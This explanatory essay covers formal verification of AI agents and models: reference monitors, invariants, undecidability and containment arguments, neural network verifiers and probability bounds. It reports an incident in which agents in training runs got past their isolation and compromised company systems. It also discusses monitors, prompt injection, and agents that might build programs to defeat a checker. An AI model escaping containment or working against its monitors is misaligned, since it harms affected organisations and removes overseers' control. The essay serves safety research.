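# Formal verification of what an AI system can access, output or affect

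## What would it mean to prove what an AI system can do?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a written requirement in every case that a mathematical description of the system covers. Engineers have long applied it to processors, compilers and operating systems, and security researchers now want to apply it to AI agents. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as an AI model that calls tools in a loop. After a user types a task, the AI model requests an action, such as an email search, and a surrounding program runs it and returns the result. These two steps repeat until the task ends.

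The AI model is the trained neural network that produces outputs. The AI system also includes the program around the model, its tools and permissions, and the machines it all runs on. Most proofs in this area are about these other parts. They show that, under stated assumptions, certain accesses or actions cannot occur, even if the model is dishonest or incompetent.

### Reading, output and effect

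A proof about what an AI system can do may concern the information the system can read, the output it can emit, or the things its actions can change. These categories overlap with an older classification in computer security from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which divided violations into unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification and unauthorized denial of use. Releasing information requires both reading it and outputting it, and modification is an effect.

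Suppose a company runs an office assistant. It may read one folder of invoices and one mailbox, fetch web pages from eight approved hosts, send mail to addresses in the company's directory, and pay invoices up to 500 in total. Its owner might want these properties:

| Object of proof | Property | What the property leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The assistant reads only files in the folder, messages in the mailbox and pages from the eight hosts | A permitted message may be false, or may carry an attacker's instructions |
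| Output | Every mail goes to an address in the directory, and every page request to one of the eight hosts | A permitted mail may contain anything from the folder |
| Effect | All payments together come to no more than 500 | The money may go to the wrong supplier |

Each row is a safety property, meaning that it forbids a bad event, so any violation shows up at a definite point in the record of what the assistant did. An assistant that refuses every request satisfies every property in the table, so usefulness needs separate evidence. The effect property extends only as far as the payment service's ledger. Guaranteed Safe AI, a framework that adds a mathematical model of the world outside the computer, aims to cover effects beyond that.

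### A test and a proof of the same limit

Take the payment limit. A tester might run the assistant ten thousand times on sample mailboxes, some with hostile messages in them, and find no run that paid out more than 500. That covers ten thousand runs, and an attacker gets to choose the next one. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force on sharing one computer among people with different clearances, made this complaint about "tiger teams", groups who try to break into a system in order to test it. A team that gets in has found a flaw. If the team fails, the security of the system is simply unknown. (At the time, none of the known teams had failed.)

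Saltzer and Schroeder argued that security is hard to prove because the requirement is negative. A designer must show that no unauthorized use can happen, which requires anticipating every threat. Ordinary use exposes few flaws, because users seldom try the improper actions that would reveal them.

A proof starts from a specification, which states precisely what the system must always or never do, and a formal model, which describes the system in mathematics. The proof is about that description. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives a compact formal model for tool calls. The model has a set of states, a starting state $s_0$, a transition function $\Delta$ that maps a state and a proposed call to the next state, and a policy $\Pi$ that marks each state Allow or Block. When the agent proposes a call $t$ in state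 $s$, a monitor suspends the call and computes $s' = \Delta(s,t)$. If $\Pi(s')$ is Block, the call never runs and the state remains $s$. Otherwise the tool runs and $s'$ becomes the current state.

For the office assistant's payments, the state can be a single number $p$, the amount paid so far, which starts at 0. A call to pay an amount $a$ changes $p$ to $p + a$, and the policy blocks every state in which $p$ exceeds 500. The proof is an induction:

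1. At the start $p = 0$, so $p \le 500$.
2. Suppose $p \le 500$ before some call. If the monitor blocks the call, $p$ does not change. If the monitor allows it, then $p + a \le 500$, because the monitor allows nothing else.
3. So $p \le 500$ after any number of calls, in any order and for any amounts.

An invariant is a statement that is true at the start and that every permitted step keeps true. A proof that uses an invariant does not depend on why the AI model asked for a payment.

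If a programmer compares each payment with 500 but forgets the running total, every test with one invoice still passes. The proof fails at step 2, however, because when $p = 300$ the program allows another payment of 300, which raises $p$ to 600.

The induction is short because the formal model omits nearly everything, and some of the omissions matter. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a policy language and a verified authorization core for agents, assumes in its formal results that calls arrive one at a time. Without that assumption, the office assistant could exceed its spending limit. If it has already paid 300, two payments of 150 might arrive together, each pass a check against the old total, and bring the sum to 600. Refunds are another problem if the formal model counts them as negative payments, because each refund then makes room for more spending, which the owner may not have intended.

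A verification method is sound if it never reports that a property holds in the formal model when the property fails there. A sound method may still reject something harmless. Solko-Breslin and colleagues need soundness when the monitor's facts are uncertain. Suppose a policy forbids sending an outside service anything that depends on a sensitive message, and a classifier gives one earlier message a 0.45 probability of being sensitive and another 0.25. A monitor that treats any message below 0.50 as not sensitive clears both. But the probability that at least one is sensitive could be as high as 0.70, the sum of the two, if they are never both sensitive.

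Their method computes an upper bound on the total risk without assuming that the errors are independent. If the bound is below the threshold, so is the true risk. The drawback is that the monitor sometimes blocks a harmless call. The bound also depends on the classifier's measured error rates. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot shift those rates, which is a strong assumption for a classifier that reads text from strangers.

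### What the proof has to trust

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, other companies and several universities, includes in it the host operating system, the mechanisms that isolate the agent, the policy, and the component that applies the policy. For the office assistant, it would also include the stored running total, which the agent must not be able to edit, and the part of the payment tool that turns an approved request into a transfer of the same amount.

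The policy is a particular concern on that list because enforcing it does not show that it expresses what its owner wanted. *Agenra* gives two examples. A monitor cannot enforce a rule that nobody wrote, and if an attacker has tampered with the address directory, the monitor can follow its lookup rule correctly and still let mail go to the wrong person. The office assistant's output property would then still be true as written, even if the invoices went to a stranger.

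### The reference monitor

The component that checks each attempt against the policy has had a name since 1972. Anderson's report pictured a table with a row for every user or program and a column for every file, device or program that somebody might want to use. Each cell lists the permitted kinds of access, such as reading or writing. A reference monitor checks every attempted access against the table before the access happens. The report set three requirements for any real mechanism that does this job:

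- It must be tamper-proof.
- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure.

Anderson applied these to a commercial system of the day, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, but the system did not always invoke this check, because it lapsed whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to analyse completely.

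The report called for two pieces of evidence before anyone certified a system: a proof that the formal model is secure, and a demonstration that the implementation corresponds to that model. It also listed what the concept leaves to other measures: confirming who the users are, guarding the building and protecting the communication lines. It assumed that the hardware works.

Complete mediation means that every access and action must go through the reference monitor. For an agent, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies this condition at what it calls the action boundary, which covers file access, command execution, network communication and changes to stored state. Reads need mediation too, and *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a monitor that rules on every request and every read of untrusted content. A tool call returns only whether the monitor allowed it,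 so outside content can reach the agent only through reads, which the monitor can refuse. The monitor can also change permissions while the agent runs. For example, it might withdraw the office assistant's payment tool after the assistant opens a web page, because the page could contain a prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in data that redirect what an AI system does.

Mediation is hard when the checkpoint receives the wrong kind of event. If the office assistant worked a browser by mouse clicks, a payment on a bank's website would reach the monitor as a click at a screen position, and the monitor could not apply the limit of 500. Christodorescu and colleagues regard rules about clicks and keystrokes as brittle for this reason. A typed action avoids the problem by requiring the agent to choose from a fixed set of declared forms, such as "pay this amount to this supplier". The approved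 list of eight hosts follows a related principle from Saltzer and Schroeder, that a system should refuse access by default and grant it only under stated conditions. A list of forbidden hosts would not block a new host that an attacker registered.

### Why the AI model gets no trust

One could instead rely on training the AI model to respect the limits. Christodorescu and colleagues object that this puts the AI model inside the trusted computing base, a role it suits poorly. The same prompt can yield different outputs. If a monitor correctly refuses 99 per cent of unauthorized requests, an attacker can still look for the 1 per cent it lets through. And because an AI model works on continuous quantities, search techniques can find harmless-looking inputs that cause a violation. Nobody can prove that a large language model will always enforce a policy.

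Using another AI model as the guard does not fix this. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that such a guard has no formal specification of which actions it should refuse after which earlier events, so no one can prove that it refuses the right ones, and that hostile input can also mislead it.

The usual approach is to treat the AI model as an operating system treats an unknown program. The security argument does not depend on how the model behaves, and the monitor has to hold even if the model attacks it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) treats AI model outputs, retrieved documents, tool results and messages from other agents as data that cannot grant permission. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) places trust in a handful of conventional components, including a parser, a policy engine and an append-only log, and allows no language model in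 any of them. In late 2026, *ConfGuard* (2026), which proposes a monitor for industrial maintenance agents, described a fixed policy outside the AI model as the dominant pattern of defence. Containment verification, the strictest form of this approach, seeks proofs that hold for any output the AI model might produce.

Some critics reply that a capable enough agent will find a weakness in whatever confines it. They can point to the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluation runs got past their isolation and compromised systems at both companies, with no outside attacker directing them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the incident to a failure to apply complete mediation and related principles along the whole boundary, and denies that it shows containment is hopeless. That seems fair, but it concedes a lot to the critics, because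 the boundary of a real deployment includes shared services too large to meet Anderson's size requirement.

### How the field ranks formal verification

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance among 68 projects covering the whole AI security field. Most of the writers work for Irregular, an AI security company, or RAND, a research organisation. They held five scoping interviews, then a workshop where 14 experts from industry, government and civil society rated the projects' importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take.

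The scoring converted ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them, so a project's score depends mostly on how many people gave it a 5. Formal verification scored 35.20, which corresponds to roughly three in ten raters giving it a 5. It ranked tenth until the writers merged two information-sharing items above it. Its cost-effectiveness score, which divides importance by effort and by the number of existing efforts plus one, was 0.03, compared with 2.29 for the leader, a public hub of security resources. The experts rated "provable prevention" of specific actions by an unaligned AI system, such as copying itself out, but the finished chapter covers security properties of infrastructure generally.

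That chapter proposes seven projects:

- a proved cap on how much data a machine, process or agent can upload to outside networks
- proved limits on the rate at which information passes between agents that share resources
- verified networks and hypervisors (the software that divides one computer into several virtual ones), to make information flows inside a data centre certain
- programming environments whose interfaces no component can bypass
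- system configurations that state the desired result, such as which agents may communicate, with a proof that the implementation delivers it
- logs with guarantees of completeness and integrity
- tools to check that an AI system's rewrite of a program behaves as the original did

All seven measures concern software and machines, and none requires a theorem about a neural network. The chapter adds that the measures must let agents do productive work, because organisations will deploy agents widely in any case.

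Some of the writers stand to gain from this advice. Everett Smith co-founded Watertight AI, a startup that makes oversight tools for agents, and the disclosure statement lists formal verification among the recommendations closely aligned with its products. Three others work for Irregular, which sells testing and auditing services and whose staff helped design the ranking method. RAND had reviewers with no financial stake examine the paper, and they were shown these disclosures. Workshop participants produced the ranking and individual writers wrote the chapters afterwards, so Smith's interest bears more on the choice of projects than on formal verification's ninth place. At most 14 invited people contributed to that ranking, and they rated what would be worth having, not whether anyone could build it.

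## Why can't every possible behaviour be checked?

The most direct way to prove a property is to check every case, but an AI model has too many. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^{100} = 10^{500}$ possible 100-token outputs. A computer that checked a billion billion outputs a second would need about $10^{482}$ seconds to check them all.

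Undecidability is a different obstacle from size, though people often confuse the two. A question about programs is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program, even with unlimited time. Undecidability therefore limits any general-purpose checker, whereas size limits what anyone can check on a real, finite machine.

### State explosion

A model checker automatically checks every case in a formal model. It begins at the starting state, follows every permitted step, records each new state it reaches and stops when it finds no more. If it reaches a state that violates the specification, it returns the path that led there. If it finishes without reaching one, the formal model satisfies the specification.

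Checking every case is easy for the office assistant's payment limit. If payments come in whole units, the total $p$ has 501 permitted values, from 0 to 500. But suppose the owner also wants the assistant never to pay an invoice twice, and the folder holds 200 invoices. The formal model must then record whether each invoice has been paid, which gives $2^{200}$ combinations, or about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$. Each independent part multiplies the number of states, so a machine with $m$ bits of memory has $2^m$ states. This growth is called state explosion. Good model checkers represent many states with one formula, which delays the explosion but does not prevent it.

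Adding agents multiplies the number of possible states in the same way. If one agent can be in $N$ situations, $n$ agents together can be in $N^n$. Checking each agent alone does not avoid the problem. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows this with two agents. One only ever sends a number. The other runs a dangerous program if it receives that number, and otherwise stops. Each agent is safe alone, but together they can run the dangerous program.

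Bounded model checking limits the search to runs of at most $k$ steps. The tool writes a logical formula that is true of exactly those runs within the limit that violate the specification. It then passes the formula to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a formula over numbers, strings and similar data can be satisfied. Any solution is a violating run. If there is no solution, no run of $k$ steps or fewer violates the specification, for any input the formal model allows. This is a much stronger guarantee than a batch of tests gives, but longer runs may still violate the specification.

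The faulty payment program that forgets the running total passes when the check is limited to $k = 1$ step. With $k = 2$, the solver finds a failure with two payments of 300. In a formal model with $N$ states, a bound of $N - 1$ steps would cover every reachable state, because any reachable state can be reached without repeating a state. But state explosion makes $N$ too large for this bound to be practical.

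How much a bounded search misses depends on who wrote the program. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions and looked for a forbidden operation within a fixed number of steps. About 1.6 per cent of the programs were unsafe. An 8-step search missed none of the unsafe programs of length 4 but 30.2 per cent of those of length 24. A 64-step search missed two programs in the whole sample, and a 128-step search missed none. (He left out programs whose status he could not settle.)

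These figures are reassuring only for programs not designed to evade the search. Pérez-Acle also wrote a short program that goes through the even numbers above 2 and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program passed at every bound up to a million steps. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted, holds that no such number exists, so nobody knows whether the program is safe.

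### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The Goldbach program performs the forbidden operation only if its search ends. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program eventually stops on a given input, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it correctly in every case. Suppose some program $D$ did. Then someone could write a program $G$ that takes the code of any program and uses $D$ to check whether that program halts when given its own code. $G$ loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. When $G$ is run on its own code, it loops if $D$ answers that it halts and halts if $D$ answers that it loops, so $D$ is wrong about $G$.

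Running a program for long enough will confirm that it halts, if it does, but no amount of waiting can confirm that a program will never halt. The same is true of safety properties. Running a program can reveal a violation, but in general no finite run can rule out a later one.

Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to almost any question about what programs do. His theorem covers every property that depends on a program's behaviour rather than its text, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, give the example of whether an agent ever takes an action outside its permitted set.

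*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets out the proof, which reduces the halting problem to any such question. The proof starts with a program $q$ that has the property and assumes that a program that never returns anything lacks it. For any program $M$ and input $w$, one can build a new program that first simulates $M$ on $w$ and then, if the simulation ends, behaves exactly like $q$. The new program has the property if and only if $M$ halts on $w$, so an algorithm that decided the property for every program would solve the halting problem. If a program that never returns anything does have the property, the same construction works with a $q$ that lacks it.

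### The argument that superintelligence cannot be contained

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to AI that far surpasses human intelligence. They had circulated a first version in 2016. Their argument has five steps:

1. A superintelligent machine is a program $R$ that takes the state of the world, $D$, as input and acts on the world. It can simulate any other program.
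2. Containing it requires a function $\text{Harm}(R, D)$ that always finishes and returns true exactly when running $R$ on $D$ would harm humans. A controller would use this answer to disable harmful runs and allow all others.
3. The language in which $R$ is written contains an operation, HarmHumans, that harms people and takes a finite time.
4. For any program $T$ and input $I$, the program $\text{HaltHarm}(T, I)$ runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation and then calls HarmHumans. It harms people if and only if $T$ halts on $I$.
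5. If Harm worked for every program, applying it to HaltHarm would solve the halting problem. So Harm cannot exist, and neither can the controller.

The proof is sound and is essentially Rice's. It shows that no single procedure gives the right verdict on every program, but a particular program may still have a proof of safety. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Anyone can predict what it will do. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. An engineer who wants a verified system can write the program and its proof together and abandon any design whose proof fails.

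This reply has limits, because the Goldbach program is short and specific, yet nobody can certify it. Pérez-Acle proves more generally that any checker that is never wrong will fail to certify some safe program about as long as the checker itself. This program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. Certifying the program would therefore make the checker wrong, so no certificate exists and the program never performs the operation. An engineer has no reason to write such a program, but an AI agent working against the checker might.

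Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection about particular programs. They acknowledge that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but they think a machine able to help with epidemics or climate change could not do so under such restrictions. CSER answers that engineers could design even a very capable system not to run arbitrary programs. Current practice supports Alfonseca and colleagues, since developers routinely let agents write and run code.

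I think a better reply would let the agent run any program and instead question the controller in step 2, which must check a whole program before it runs. A reference monitor checks each action when the program attempts it. Under a monitor that forbids HarmHumans, HaltHarm would run $T$, perhaps forever. If $T$ halted, the monitor would block the call to HarmHumans that follows, so nobody would need to know in advance whether $T$ halts.

 

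The monitor has to recognise the forbidden action. It can read the amount of a payment, but no real programming language has an instruction that means "harm humans". The problem also becomes undecidable again if the monitor classifies submitted code by what the code would do. Franco and Gershenson prove that no filter can block every program that behaves like a given dangerous one and allow all the rest. A list of approved tools does not help if one of them is an interpreter, a tool that runs whatever program it receives, because the dangerous program then arrives as data. The monitor also has to check the actions that the code attempts while running.

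### Systems that always halt

Melo and colleagues accept the undecidability result but stress that it concerns arbitrary AI systems. They propose building systems from parts with proved properties, combined only in ways that preserve those properties, and requiring every system to halt. A network with a fixed number of layers already halts because it performs a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input. If the input has $L$ bits, a checker could run all $2^L$ inputs and pass each output to a "judge" function that marks it acceptable or not. They call this decidable but intractable. As an option that needs less computation, they suggest running the judge on each output as the system produces it and replacing any rejected output with a harmless one.

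The title of their paper overstates what halting achieves. Halting does not make a system safe, as they acknowledge, and they assume that someone has already written the judge function. Halting is also not enough for decidability if inputs can be of any length. For example, a program that tests whether an even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes always halts, but the claim that it always answers yes is Goldbach's conjecture, which remains unproven. Decidability therefore depends heavily on the limit of $L$ bits.

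### From a finite network to an agent

A language model with fixed weights and a bounded context (a cap on the text it can take in at once) is a finite function. This holds even with random sampling, because one can treat the random bits as further input. In principle a table could list every input with its output, so undecidability is no obstacle to checking a single such network. But there are too many inputs to check them all. With 100,000 possible tokens and a context of 100,000 tokens, the model has about $10^{500{,}000}$ full-length inputs.

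An agent runs a language model in a loop. The model's outputs start programs, the results enter its context, and it may write notes that it reads many steps later. An earlier version of *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) points out that a language model that always halts can become part of an agent that does not. A counter that forces the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps restores the guarantee that it halts.

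Franco and Gershenson identify three limits that make it possible to decide whether a deterministic agent ever requests a dangerous program, provided that a program can recognise the dangerous ones. They cap the number of entries in the agent's context at $L$, the size of each entry at $B$ and the running time of each tool call. The agent then has at most $(B+3)^L$ possible contexts, so it must eventually stop or repeat a context, and simulating it until then answers the question. Removing any one of the three caps makes the question undecidable again.

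The resulting bound is usually too large to be useful. Ten entries of 64 bits each already allow more than $10^{192}$ contexts. The calculation also assumes that tools keep no memory between calls, and a one-gigabyte notes file alone would have $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible contents. A cleverer checker that reads the agent's code or weights can't always avoid a huge computation either. Franco and Gershenson show that the capped problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with moderate memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe that such problems have no fast general solution.

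Checking is similarly difficult when it covers only what a program does within a time limit. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker which is always right about what programs do within $T$ steps must take roughly $T$ steps on some of them. The hard case is a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. He built such programs against eight checkers, and only the one that simulated the full $T$ steps was right. In the worst case, screening a program in advance takes no less computation than running it in isolation and blocking the forbidden operation if it occurs.

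Franco and Gershenson conclude that formal safety verification of agents is "practically impossible", though they add that safe agents may still be possible. Their theorems support a narrower claim, about checkers that must work on any agent. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* goes further and infers from undecidability that sufficiently powerful AI will be irreducibly unpredictable. But a system can be unpredictable in most respects and still have a proved limit on the payments it can make.

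### Proof without enumeration

Abstraction replaces a detailed formal model with a coarser one that allows every behaviour the detailed one allows, and perhaps others. If the coarser model cannot reach a bad state, neither can the detailed one. To prove that the payment limit holds, the owner can drop the 200 invoice marks and keep only the total, which brings the formal model back to 501 permitted states.

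That version is too coarse to show that the assistant never pays an invoice twice. Without the marks, the formal model allows a second payment, so the model checker reports a violation that the real monitor would block. A better abstraction tracks whether one arbitrarily chosen invoice is in the paid or unpaid state and ignores the other 199. Because the choice was arbitrary, a proof for that invoice covers all 200.

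Induction, as in the proof that $p \le 500$, avoids searching through runs by reasoning about one arbitrary step. The hard part is finding an invariant strong enough that if it holds before a step, it also holds after it.

Restricting a system makes the proof easier. Pérez-Acle describes a gatekeeper that admits only a checkable set of programs. The set must include every required program and no forbidden ones, but it can leave out other safe programs. The verifier for eBPF, a technology for running small programs inside an operating system's kernel, likewise admits only programs it can prove safe. Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs, instead charges for each step of computation, which limits the computation in each transaction. With proof-carrying code, the supplier of a program must include a proof, which the recipient only has to check.

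Restricting which programs are allowed also excludes some safe ones. Pérez-Acle measured this for a very crude rule, which admits a program only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it. Among all possible miniature programs with three states, the rule admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe ones, and with five states it admitted 47.3 per cent. More careful rules admit more safe programs, but they take more work to design and prove correct.

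## What can be proved about the AI model's own outputs?

Abstraction also works on neural networks. A network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, so a verifier can follow a whole set of inputs through it at once. The user states an input region, such as every image that differs from a given photograph by at most 1/255 in each colour value, and an output property, such as the label still being "stop sign". The verifier then finds an input in the region that violates the property, proves that none exists, or runs out of time without an answer.

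### Following a region through a network

The simplest technique, interval propagation, computes a lower and an upper bound for every value inside the network. Many of the networks that people verify use the function $\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Take a tiny network with one input $x$ between 0 and 1:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

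The two hidden values are always equal, so the true output is always 0. Interval propagation does not track this relationship and finds only that $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie in $[0,1]$. For the lower bound on $y$ it subtracts the largest $h_2$ from the smallest $h_1$, which gives $-1$, and for the upper bound it does the reverse, which gives 1. The result, $[-1,1]$, is sound because it contains every true output, but it is too wide to prove even that $y$ stays below 0.5.

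Cutting the input region into ten equal pieces shrinks the bounds on each piece to $[-0.1, 0.1]$. But a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, and halving the range of each makes $2^{3072}$ pieces.

A finer abstraction keeps the hidden values as expressions in $x$. On $[0,1]$ the ReLU leaves $x$ unchanged, so $y = x - x = 0$ exactly. If $x$ can range over $[-1,1]$, the ReLU bends at 0 and no single line describes it. The verifier can still bound it between the lines $x/2$ and $(x+1)/2$, which gives $-0.5 \le y \le 0.5$. If these bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the region at the bend and calculates exactly on each side. The best current verifiers combine linear bounds with splitting. However, if $n$ neurons bend within their input ranges, splitting may require as many as $2^n$ cases.

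Guy Katz and colleagues, who built an early verifier called Reluplex, proved in 2017 that this kind of problem is NP-complete, so, like checking a capped agent, it probably has no algorithm that is fast in every case.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems from the latest annual contest for verifiers that illustrates the difficulty. Each problem turns a logical formula into a network with one hidden layer, whose inputs stand for the formula's true-or-false variables. For example, a neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(c - a - b)$ gives 1 when the clause "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$" is false and 0 when it is true. Other neurons reject inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. The network can then reach a certain output only if some assignment makes the whole formula true. A verifier that was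 fast on every network would therefore also be fast at deciding whether a formula can be made true, which is a famously hard problem in logic.

### What the verifiers can handle

Verification is usually easier than the worst case, and verifiers have improved a great deal. One long-standing benchmark uses 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first verified these networks, checking a single property took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The 2026 verification competition set a time limit of under two minutes per property.

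The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a violation in the rest. These networks give an idea of the range:

| Network | Parameters | Input values | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | Every point in a box around a sentence gets the same class |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | The turn advice obeys stated rules |
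| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The label survives changes of up to 1/255 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The label survives changes to between one and all of the input values |

The 94 per cent figure is weak evidence about networks in general, because people picked or built many of these problems to suit verifiers. The vision transformers are the closest in design to language models, but their designers cut them down to two or three layers because full-sized ones were too hard to verify. Llama-3.3-70B, an openly published language model, has 70 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as VGGNet16 and nearly a million times as many as the larger vision transformer. Frontier models are probably larger still. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even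 a model with a few billion parameters is far beyond what these tools can usefully verify.

Training a network to be easier to verify reduces its accuracy. One network in the competition labels 83.5 per cent of a set of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0 per cent of the images would keep their correct label under changes of up to 2/255. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures fall to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

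With language, it is also hard to define the input region, and faster verifiers would not solve this. "Every way of asking this question" is harder to define than a small change to a pixel. The sentence classifiers in the table were verified using the usual workaround. A language model first turns a sentence and several paraphrases into lists of numbers, and the verifier checks the smallest box that contains them all. The proof covers every point in the box, including points that match no sentence. It doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a new paraphrase can fall outside the box.

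### Why rounding matters

Computers store most of a network's numbers in floating point, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ comes out as 0, because the 1 disappears in rounding, while $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ comes out as 1. Chips and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may therefore fail for the network as it runs, if the output lies close to the limit that the property sets.

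The competition had to change its rules because of this. Earlier contests accepted violations that met the conditions to within a small tolerance. This tolerance changed the property being checked, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another received credit for a "violation" of it. The 2026 rules check each claimed violation by running the network in one fixed software environment, and only a violation that meets the conditions exactly can count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline cases reproducible but does not settle them, because another machine might round differently.

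The verifier is also software that can have bugs, so it belongs in the trusted computing base. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked wrong or that lacked a required counterexample. One tool had 955 such answers, largely because of a late bug, and the winner had one. A claimed violation is easy to check by running the network on the input that is said to cause it, but users usually have to trust a claim that no violation exists. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

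### Bounding the chance of a bad response

A language model produces a probability for each possible next token, and a sampler picks one. Almost any text has some tiny probability, so asking whether the model *can* ever produce a bad response is often pointless. Recently, researchers have instead asked how likely a bad response is.

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, bound that probability for one prompt at a time. The user supplies a check that marks any complete response as acceptable or not. Their program, also called BEAVER, then explores the tree of possible responses:

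1. It starts with the empty response and knows nothing, so the probability of an acceptable response lies between 0 and 1.
2. It takes the most probable item that is still unresolved. If this is an unfinished response, BEAVER runs the language model once to get the probability of every possible next token. If it is a finished response, BEAVER applies the check.
3. The lower bound is the total probability of the finished responses that passed. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those that failed.
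4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until every unresolved item is very improbable, or until it reaches a limit on the number of runs.

Suppose the office assistant's model is answering a supplier, and a reply fails the check if it contains a bank account number. If BEAVER has found passing replies with a total probability of 0.63 and failing ones with a total of 0.10, the remaining 0.27 belongs to replies it has not yet classified. The probability that the model's reply passes is therefore between 0.63 and 0.90. These bounds are correct even if BEAVER stops early, but they are wider than they would be after a longer search.

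BEAVER works on models far too large for network verifiers. The prompt is fixed, so BEAVER only has to run the network forwards on specific inputs, whereas a network verifier has to reason about a whole region of possible inputs.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts for each of three tasks: leaking private email addresses, writing insecure code and producing toxic text. They called a prompt risky if the probability of an acceptable response was below 0.9. On toxicity, BEAVER proved 279 prompts risky for Llama-3.3-70B, while a method that sampled complete responses on the same budget proved 34. Sampling is less efficient because it can repeat a response, which adds no information. Each prompt took about two minutes to check.

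The code results were less decisive. For one model, Qwen2.5-14B, BEAVER proved 120 prompts risky and 19 safe, but could not settle the other 161. The responses were also very short, with limits of 32 tokens for code and toxicity and 16 for email addresses. A response that reached the limit counted as complete, so the bounds don't cover what the model would have written next. With longer responses, the number of cases again grows explosively.

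The guarantee also depends on the check. For toxicity, the check was a separate AI classifier with a cut-off score, so the theorem concerns what that classifier would flag. The bounds apply only to sampling from the model's unmodified probabilities, which the verifier must be able to read. Outsiders therefore can't analyze a model they can reach only through a company's interface, though the company could run the analysis itself.

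Models that write out their reasoning before they answer need a different method, because the reasoning is too long to explore. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled pieces of reasoning and bounded the answer that followed each one. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check, the answer was still provably risky in 22 per cent of cases for one such model and 49 per cent for another, so reading the reasoning alone would have missed these cases.

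### From one prompt to many

To cover more than one prompt, researchers choose a probability distribution over prompts and sample from it. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for describing such distributions. A Lumos program picks parts of a graph at random, turns them into a prompt, and passes the model's response to a judge that marks it good or bad. If the samples are independent, the standard Clopper–Pearson formula converts the count of good responses into a range that contains the true rate with a chosen confidence, usually 95 per cent.

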